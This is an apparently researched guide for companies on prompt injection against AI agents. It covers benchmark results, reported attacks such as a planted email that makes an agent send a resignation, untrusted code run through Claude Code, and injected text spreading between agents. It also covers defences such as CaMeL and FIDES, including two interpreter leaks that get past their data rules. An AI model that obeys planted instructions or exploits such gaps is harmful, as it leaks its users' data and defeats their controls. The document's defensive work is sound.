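Anthropic's September card also includes new results from the coding test described earlier, in which the attacking program had already practised on the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan developed the program, called Shade, which improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario.

Anthropic ran the test with and without its injection screening, which checks each tool result before the model acts on it and flags text that looks like a planted instruction.

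| Model | Successful attempts, no screening | Scenarios broken, no screening | Successful attempts, with screening | Scenarios broken, with screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

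*All four models reasoned before acting.*

These results reverse the order in the fixed benchmark, where Fable 5.1 was the most resistant model, with an attack success rate of 0.3% in coding even after 15 attempts. Shade succeeded in 9.26% of single attempts against Fable 5.1, which failed in more than three quarters of the scenarios. Sonnet 5, a smaller and less capable model, was far more resistant to Shade.

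Part of the gap comes from Shade's practice on the same scenarios. The switch to Opus 4.8 might also explain some of it. Shade learned on earlier Claude models, so it may do especially well when an older model takes over. The two Fable models have almost identical results, which would fit this explanation. If so, the switch, which is a safeguard against hacking and biological misuse, has made Fable easier to hijack in coding work. Anthropic's figures for the fixed benchmark don't show such an effect, but those attacks weren't tailored to Opus 4.8, so the effect might not appear there.

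Screening helped much more against a single attempt than against a persistent attacker. It cut the success rate per attempt by 78% for Fable 5.1 and 85% for Opus 5, but it cut the number of broken scenarios by only 42% and 59%. With screening on, about one attempt in 250 succeeded against Opus 5, yet 200 attempts per scenario still broke more than a quarter of the scenarios.

Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of being caught, which is true of 200 attempts on one company. But an attacker can also send the same text to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic notes elsewhere in the same card, or publish it on a page that many agents visit. Each victim then sees only one attempt and has no pattern to notice.

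The effect of reasoning before acting is less clear than older cards suggest. Gray Swan discovered that runs it had labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models had used reasoning. In the corrected coding test without screening, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded slightly more often with reasoning off (3.61%) than on (2.68%), while attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded slightly less often with it off (0.15%) than on (0.30%). In the competition's transfer test, reasoning lowered the attack success rate for Kimi K2 from 35% to 30%. A company should test its agent in the reasoning mode it intends to use.

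### OpenAI, Google, Meta and the open-weight developers

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on November 9, and the September results don't automatically apply to the new model. PromptArmor's FrontierBreach provides an outside measurement and also covers recent models from most other large developers.

PromptArmor took the tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional work. The attacker's aims include stealing data, encrypting files for ransom and tampering with systems. The results are for "k=5", which normally means five attempts.

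| Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.4%; Gemini 4 Argon: 4.3%; Gemini 3.6 Flash: 22.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2: 10.0%; Claude Opus 5: 10.0% |
| Meta | Muse Wonder: 15.2%; Muse Spark 1.1: 38.6% |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small: 30.0%; Inkling: 39.0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max: 30.5%; Qwen3.7-Max: 36.2% |
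| Moonshot | Kimi K3: 31.4%; Kimi K3.1 Pro: 50.0% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7: 33.3%; Grok 4.5: 91.4% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3: 37.1%; GLM-5.2: 39.0% |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash: 49.5%; V4-Pro: 51.4% |
| Reflection | Beam 1.0: 72.9% |

The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models are about four points either way, so their order means little. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over the Claude models is probably real on this set of tasks. The models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which usually publish their models' weights, all have rates of 31% or more. Newer models did better in most families, but attacks worked considerably more often on Kimi K3.1 Pro than on Kimi K3.

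The best models did much worse on FrontierBreach than on the Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 10.0% of the time with five attempts on FrontierBreach, but 3.6% of the time with ten attempts in Anthropic's September results. The tasks, attacks and settings all differ, and PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort. Opus 5 still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both tests. Neither publisher is neutral, since PromptArmor sells protection for AI systems and Anthropic was reporting a comparison that its own models won.

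OpenAI covers prompt injection in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026). Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives robustness scores of 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna, citing a blog's analysis of the October card. The corresponding failure rates, about 2.9% and 4.2%, can't be ranked against Anthropic's 0.1%, which comes from a different test. Cross also gives Sol a score of 99.99% for keeping to its system instructions, but that is the wrong figure to use for an agent that reads outside text.

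OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2, whose *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17. FrontierBreach doesn't include it.

A company choosing between developers can therefore compare models within Anthropic's September table, for those released by then, or within FrontierBreach, for most of the newer ones, but it can't safely combine the two into one ranking. Scores on the Gray Swan benchmark are also harder to interpret because Gray Swan helps each lab improve by giving it the competition attacks that worked on its own models and on open-weight models. A lab that trains on those attacks will probably score better on similar ones later but may not become equally resistant to new ones.

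### Whether browser injection is nearly solved

The case for optimism rests mainly on Opus 5. The day after its release, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, called it "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved the problem in browsers, because no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with auto mode on.

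Cherny's claim is reasonable. Attack success in graphical interfaces has fallen sharply since February, and even with Shade, most single attempts on Opus 5 failed. The claim about browsers goes beyond the evidence. According to Anthropic's September card, the company developed its browser attacks while testing Opus 4.7, then applied them to newer models, where they still worked without added safeguards. If the July test used attacks collected in the same way, its zero success rate means that the complete product stopped attacks developed against an older model. It doesn't show what someone could achieve by spending weeks attacking Opus 5 with auto mode switched on.

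PromptArmor likewise argues that benchmarks in general rely on outdated attacks that no longer work on the best models. Results from Anthropic and Gray Swan support this. The attack success rate against Opus 5 over 15 attempts more than doubled when Gray Swan's benchmark grew, and Fable 5.1 was almost perfect against fixed coding attacks but failed in 31 of 40 scenarios against a program that adapts its attacks.

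Neither result refutes the claim about browsers, though, because neither comes from a browser. Auto mode also blocks dangerous tool calls, which the coding test's screening doesn't do. An attack has to get past both the screening and the blocking, and the two could plausibly work much better together than either does alone. New attacks on the current browser product would settle whether the claim is true, preferably attacks by outsiders with a financial reason to succeed. Anthropic's tests of one of its models have already included a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for attacks that work.

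Outside official tests, people have kept finding successful attacks on recent models. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) reported that Fable 5 ran untrusted code in some of ten trials where the user had only asked for a summary of a software project. The agent refused in two trials, and safety classifiers reacted in four. veganmosfet judges Fable 5 probably more robust than Opus 4.8, which is consistent with the direction of Anthropic's progress, but the model was still far from immune.

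According to Cross, OpenAI's testers also found planted texts that made GPT agents pursue the attacker's goal and copy the text into emails, files and Slack posts, where other agents could read it. This happened in simulated environments, and there is no report of it spreading among real users. If it did, one success could give an attacker many further attempts from senders the next victims trust.

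Some attacks exploit gaps in the software around the model, so their success doesn't depend on how well the model resists once an instruction gets through. In May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. Cross reports that the flaws, which were in how the toolkit turned the model's output into tool calls, let planted text run unauthorised code. Researchers also used gaps in the surrounding software to get data out of Claude's web fetch tool and Microsoft's Copilot in 2026.

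If the purchasing assistant runs on one of the best current models, a crude planted page is unlikely to work on any given visit. But the company can't yet assume that an attacker will probably fail if they know which agent it uses, can edit a supplier website every day and need only one success.

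## Limiting what a misled agent can leak

A company therefore needs limits on what its agent can leak after a successful attack. Some are ordinary access controls that any builder can add. Others require rebuilding the agent so that untrusted text never reaches the model that controls its actions.

### Why no model comes with a guarantee

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that no amount of training can guarantee a model will resist hidden instructions. Their premise is that ordinary language doesn't separate instructions from data as SQL's grammar does. This holds for today's models but may not hold for every future design, since ASIDE's rotated embeddings already give a model a signal that an outsider can't forge.

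If the premise is right, a model resists planted instructions only to the extent that it has learned to. Training can make it follow them less often, but no known method eliminates the risk.

The last premise is that attackers adapt and keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who designed attacks against twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

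The argument shows that nobody can promise a rate of zero, but the rate could still be very low. Narisetty and colleagues accept this and would keep defences inside the model as one layer among several.

OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* in December 2025, after its own attacking program had found a new class of attacks on Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It offered no proof of this, only the statement that the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees "challenging".

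OpenAI still thinks the agent is worth using. It wants people to trust the agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security. Companies employ such colleagues even though they occasionally fall for scams. Willison replies that in web security, stopping 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade", because attackers look for the other 5%.

Which view is right depends on how much harm a leak would do. Suppose planted text reaches a company's agent 1,000 times a year and causes a leak 0.1% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the company has a 63% chance of at least one leak that year. That may be tolerable if the agent can read only published price lists, but not if it can read every customer's passport number.

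### Defences in the order a builder should add them

The most dependable defences are those that still work after the model has obeyed the attacker, so a builder should start with them.

**Removing a condition.** An agent can't complete the theft if it lacks any one of private data, untrusted content or an exit channel. Atlas has a logged-out mode that, according to Fortune (2025), lets ChatGPT act without account credentials. This mode removes most of the private data, so the agent can't read the user's mail or order from their account. OpenAI recommends it whenever a task doesn't need a login. The protection ends if the missing condition returns unnoticed, for example when the user pastes a contract into the chat.

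If the agent needs all three conditions, software can still **restrict outgoing requests** by refusing any whose destination the model chose, using the limits on web addresses, email recipients and outside images described earlier. This interferes with tasks that involve following links or contacting new people. Data can still leak through approved services that pass it on, or through the agent's choice among permitted links.

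Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that code running in a sandbox with only the necessary connections can still leak data through the charts and analysis it produces.

**Narrowing an agent's access limits what it can leak.** If its login opens only one project, it can leak data only from that project. A builder can also restrict the agent's tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence in which GPT-4o chose the tools it needed before it read anything, and software disabled the rest. Successful attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 152 to 20. The defence fails when the attacker needs the same tools as the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent limited to finding and moving files could still move sensitive files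 to a public drive.

A system called Progent checks each tool call against written rules about what the agent may do. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small open model, and it cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote specifically to get past the rules succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they tried only one template for that attack and didn't use computer-optimised text.

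Asking the user to confirm an action works best when the action is rare and easy to judge at a glance, such as sending one email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider confirmation a small burden on a desktop screen but a much larger one through a voice interface. A careful user can still miss data hidden in invisible characters, or approve a computer command they don't understand. People also stop reading the requests if the agent asks too often. Willison (2025) notes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

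Adding a filter that removes or flags planted instructions in what the agent reads takes little redesign and stops many crude attacks. But the filter is usually another model with the same kind of weakness. Narisetty and colleagues describe a detector called Attention Tracker that scored perfectly on standard tests but missed 69% of attacks in a different set. When attackers changed only the text separating the planted instruction from the rest, it missed all of them. Stricter filters also block more legitimate pages. A filter is worth adding to reduce the number of attacks that reach the other defences, but a builder should assume that some will get through.

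### Patterns that keep planted text away from decisions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a stricter rule for the whole agent. Once the agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm. They describe six agent designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the model does, because it never reads the text |
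| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | A planner with tools never sees untrusted text, and a reader without tools handles it | The values the reader extracts, such as an email address |
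| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and readers | The values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | The query itself, but not how the model presents the results |

The map-reduce pattern suits tasks such as finding this month's invoices and emailing them to the accounts department. A separate copy of the model reads each file and reports only whether that file is an invoice. A malicious file can be misreported as an invoice and sent to accounts, but it can't make the agent open other files.

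The other patterns can still let data escape. Suppose an attacker emails a user to request some information, and the user asks an email assistant to send it. Under the dual LLM pattern, the planner's steps are to search the mailbox, draft a reply and send it. The reader that writes the draft processes the attacker's email alongside the user's private messages, so the attacker's text can lead it to hide private data in the reply. Every step was in the plan, and the attacker is the recipient the user intended. Preventing this requires software that tracks the data as well as the sequence of actions.

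### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built CaMeL in 2025 to do both. In an example Willison explains, the user asks the agent to send Bob the document Bob requested, and says that his address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

1. A planner sees the request and the tool descriptions, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
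2. An interpreter, the software that carries out the program, fetches the notes. A reader without tools extracts the address and the document's name, in a format the program specifies.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the company's rules. If the address isn't one the company trusts, it can block the email or ask the user.

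The dual LLM pattern alone lacks the last two steps, so text planted in the notes could replace Bob's address with the attacker's.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means the agent's tool calls must follow a program based only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of that program runs, but it can't add a branch or tool call. The company's rules add a separate guarantee about where data may go.

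Both guarantees hold only if the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, the interpreter tracks data correctly, and someone writes suitable rules and keeps them up to date. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies trust in the first prompt as a gap, since a user may paste in text that an attacker wrote. It also lists manipulated output and side channels (indirect signs such as whether a program stopped).

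#### What CaMeL costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that in its original evaluation, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's stated assumptions succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

A later paper, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), found a much larger drawback. It tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with CaMeL's data rules on and off, and compared it with the paper's own agent, Randori.

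| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, rules off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, rules on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, rules on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

*Attack counts include only completed runs.*

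With so few tasks, each completion rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points or more either way, but the drop with the rules on is large and appeared with both models. The rules lower completion so much in banking because several tasks involve reading a bill or letter and acting on it, which is close to what an attacker wants the agent to do. The original 77% covered all four AgentDojo environments and used a different model, so the two results don't contradict each other.

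Planning in advance stopped the attack in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, because the attacker needed a step that would never appear in a program written for the user's task.

CaMeL can also block an attack but leave the user's task unfinished. *MetaPermit* (2026) ran it with the model MiniMax-M2.7, which usually retrieved the information but stopped before completing the task.

#### Two leaks in the interpreter

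Garby and colleagues also found two ways for CaMeL to leak data with its rules on. The interpreter marks a variable as secret when a line that changes it depends on secret data, but only if that line runs.

Suppose a program starts with two public variables, "rich" and "reset", both set to yes. If the customer's balance is above a threshold, the program sets "reset" to no. If "reset" is still yes, it sets "rich" to no. It then sends an email if "rich" is still yes. For a wealthy customer, the line that changes "rich" never runs, so the interpreter still treats "rich" as public and allows the email. The recipient learns that the balance is above the threshold.

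The other leak comes from an ordinary retry loop around the interpreter. Whether the rules block a program can depend on a secret, and the loop doesn't track that dependence. Each run can reveal one bit by testing a different yes-or-no question about the secret, so a six-digit code would take about 20 runs.

These flaws undermine the claim of a strict guarantee, but an outsider would have trouble exploiting them. The planner writes its program before it reads any planted text, so the attacker would probably need the user to paste that text into the request.

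### Tracking who wrote the data and who may read it

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is designed around labels. Its planner chooses one action at a time rather than writing a whole program in advance. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

In its most detailed form, a label lists everyone who could have written a value, $W$, and everyone who may read it, $R$. When the agent combines values $x$ and $y$, the labels combine as

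$$W(xy) = W(x)\cup W(y), \qquad R(xy)=R(x)\cap R(y).$$

Suppose only the buyer and the finance department may read a project's budget, while anyone may read a supplier's web page. Only the buyer and the finance department may then read a comparison based on both, and the supplier counts as one of its possible writers.

FIDES checks two rules before a tool call. An action with serious consequences can proceed only if trusted information led to it. A call that sends data can proceed only if everyone who would receive the data is permitted to read it. The second rule stops the purchasing assistant from putting the budget in an address on the attacker's server, no matter who asked for it. It limits what an injection can achieve but doesn't prevent the injection.

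Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that if the agent runs the same fixed sequence of steps on two sets of data that differ only in their secrets, everything it writes to public places will be the same both times. The property doesn't cover which sequence the agent chooses, so it would permit the trick that got a user's name out of Claude by opening one link per letter. The rule about trusted actions could still block that trick if the company counts opening a link as a serious action. The proof also assumes that the model is deterministic and the labels are correct, and it doesn't cover signals such as timing. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

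Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With the rules on, no attack succeeded once they had excluded scoring errors and actions the rules allowed. The cost varied by environment:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

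*Share of user tasks completed without attacks.*

According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent. The basic agent here is an ordinary agent under the same rules, which completed 42% of tasks on average, compared with 50% for FIDES. Without the rules, the ordinary agent averaged 84%, so adding FIDES to an unprotected agent would have lowered a company's completion rate by about 34 percentage points. The loss was smaller with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1. With it, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

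Randori, the agent in Garby and colleagues' table, also uses labels, but the researchers proved a stronger property for the language it runs in. If two runs differ only in secret data, an outsider sees the same things with the same probabilities, apart from any information revealed by whether a run finishes. The researchers used the proof checker Lean to verify this for every program in the language. Developers still have to label the data sources correctly and put checks on every tool that can send data.

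Randori gets more work done because its planner can approve a particular use of untrusted data in advance, such as paying the amount on a bill. Both successful attacks exploited such an approval. The user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels can't distinguish a forged bill from a real one if both come from the same source.

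### Agents that call other agents

Running CaMeL on every agent in a group doesn't protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected an orchestrator to a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL without extra data rules. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A database record contained an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

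The database agent and the orchestrator followed their programs. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from a user. The planner then wrote a program that sent the message to Julie and emailed the data to an outside address.

The team's fix gives each agent two separate inputs, one for trusted instructions and one for data its planner can't see. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains text from a tool. In tests of five models, with 949 attacks on each, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the fix reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reductions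 were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

A company that splits its assistant into a web agent and a document agent removes a condition for a leak only if the web agent can't pass free text to the document agent as an instruction.

### Agents that use a screen

Keeping a planner away from untrusted text is harder when the agent works through screenshots, because one image can contain the browser's own buttons, a company's menu and a stranger's comment. The effect of a click also depends on what is under the pointer.

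In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write the whole program before seeing the screen. Because the planner has to anticipate what might appear, the programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

The protected agent, using one plan per task, completed 28% of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. The paper's headline figure of 57% is the share of tasks completed by at least one of five plans. A user who doesn't know which plan will work should expect a rate nearer 28%. With a smaller model operating the screen, the protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one.

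An attacker can still manipulate what the reader reports, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many plans include a step for closing cookie notices. When the team put a fake notice inside an advertisement, the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Control-flow integrity didn't prevent this because the click followed the plan. Checking the screenshot against the page's code, or asking a second model, didn't reliably stop such attacks either.

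*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* presents SA-CUA, a system that hides the whole screen from the planner by default and then reveals the parts that only the site's operator can change, such as menus. A reader without tools handles the rest. Before the planner can use a value from the hidden part, the software checks it against a source the attacker can't influence, such as the user's request or contact book. An attacker can make that check fail but can't get a value of their choice approved.

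With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, none of the attacks on SA-CUA succeeded in three runs of 185 tasks. In 65 of those tasks, the planted text presented a harmful action as a necessary step. SA-CUA completed 86.2% of these 65 tasks, compared with 18.5% for Foerster and colleagues' design and 95.4% for an unprotected agent. On 36 ordinary office and computer tasks without attacks, it completed 30.6%, compared with 58.3% for the unprotected agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it used 4.2 times as many tokens, even when the provider cached repeated text.

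SA-CUA depends on the user's list of trusted sites and contacts, and assumes that nobody has broken into those sites. It also doesn't guarantee confidentiality. The agent could still post private information on a public forum by mistake, so it needs separate limits on outgoing data.

### The purchasing assistant, one defence at a time

The table applies each defence separately to the original purchasing assistant.

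| Defence | Attack path it closes | Path still open | Legitimate task it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate web and document modes, with no exit channel in document mode | A supplier's page can't reach the budget | A page can steal what the buyer types in web mode | Comparing live prices with the budget in one request |
| Fetch only exact addresses from the buyer or search results, and block outside images and links | The model can't write the budget into an address | Which search result the agent opens can reveal a little | Opening a price list linked from a supplier's page |
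| Limit internal search to supplier records | The attacker can't get budgets or other projects' files | Rival suppliers' quotes | Checking whether a quote fits the budget |
| Ask the buyer before opening a new site | A request that plainly shows the budget | Encoded figures, and approvals the buyer doesn't read | Comparing dozens of suppliers unattended |
| Filter web pages and documents | Crude or familiar planted text | New wording | Reading genuine pages that the filter mistakes for attacks |
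| Plan before reading, as in CaMeL without data rules | A page can't add a search for the budget | False prices, and data in calls the plan already contains | Research in which each page determines where to look next |
| Track permitted readers, as in FIDES | The budget can't go to an outside server | Wrong labels, and leaks through the agent's choice of steps | Sending a supplier measurements from an internal drawing |

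For most companies, the restrictions on addresses and internal search are the best place to start. Ordinary software can enforce them, and they work no matter how persuasive the planted text is. The buyer can then compare the quote with the budget without using the assistant.

If buyers need linked price lists, the company can use a simple form of tracking that lets the assistant follow links until its first internal search in a conversation. After that, the software allows only exact addresses from the buyer or search results, until a new conversation starts with no memory of the old one. A page could still make the assistant leak what the buyer typed before the internal search, so the assistant should tell buyers to leave confidential details out of web requests.

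### Before release

The company should release the agent only if it passes all of these checks:

1. **The inventory is current.** The three lists cover every tool, data source and exit channel in the version about to go live.
2. **The controls work without the model's help.** A tester puts a marker in the private data and makes the forbidden tool calls directly. If the marker reaches an outside server through a channel that the software should block, the release stops.
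3. **The agent has faced an adaptive attacker who knows its defences.** Before the test, the owner of the data sets the largest acceptable loss and the number of attempts.
4. **The agent can still do its job.** The tester runs ordinary tasks with every defence on. If too many fail, staff will look for ways around the controls.
5. **Investigators can reconstruct a run.** The company keeps full tool calls, tool results and answers, and can get the provider's logs for a hosted agent.
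6. **Someone can switch it off.** A named person can disable each exit channel and cancel the agent's logins, and has practised doing so.

A change to the model, system prompt, tools or list of approved sites can make an agent fail a check it previously passed, so the company should repeat the relevant checks after each change.

### When a leak is suspected

The company should immediately disable the channel suspected of leaking data for every user, because the same planted text may have reached others. If it doesn't know which channel carried the data, it should disable every channel that could have. Before anyone resets the agent, investigators should save the conversation, the agent's memory and the stored tool results. They shouldn't rely on the agent's explanation of what happened.

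The company should cancel and replace every password, access key, login session and file-sharing link that the agent could read during the suspected attack. Replacing only those visible in the agent's outgoing requests isn't enough, because the agent may have sent others in encoded form. The new credentials should stay out of the agent's reach until the repair is complete. The company can't replace a leaked budget, but it can warn its purchasing staff before the next price negotiation.

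**To find the planted text**, investigators can start from the outgoing request and work backwards to the search that produced the data, then to the untrusted text the agent had read before that search. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes records that make this much easier by linking each piece of data to its source, the changes made to it and its destination. Without such records, someone has to read the stored tool results in reverse order. The text may be in an old email, in the agent's memory or on a malicious website that shows it only to agents. After finding it, investigators should search other mailboxes and shared folders for copies, save one as evidence, and remove the rest from anywhere the agent can read.

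A tester should run the saved text several times in an isolated copy of the unrepaired agent, since an attack that worked once may fail on the next run. If the leak recurs, the tester repeats the attack on the repaired agent, using new wording and the other channels through which data could leave. If the leak never recurs, the investigators may have found the wrong text, or the agent may have leaked the data without an attacker. The channel that leaked the data should stay closed until they know which explanation is correct.
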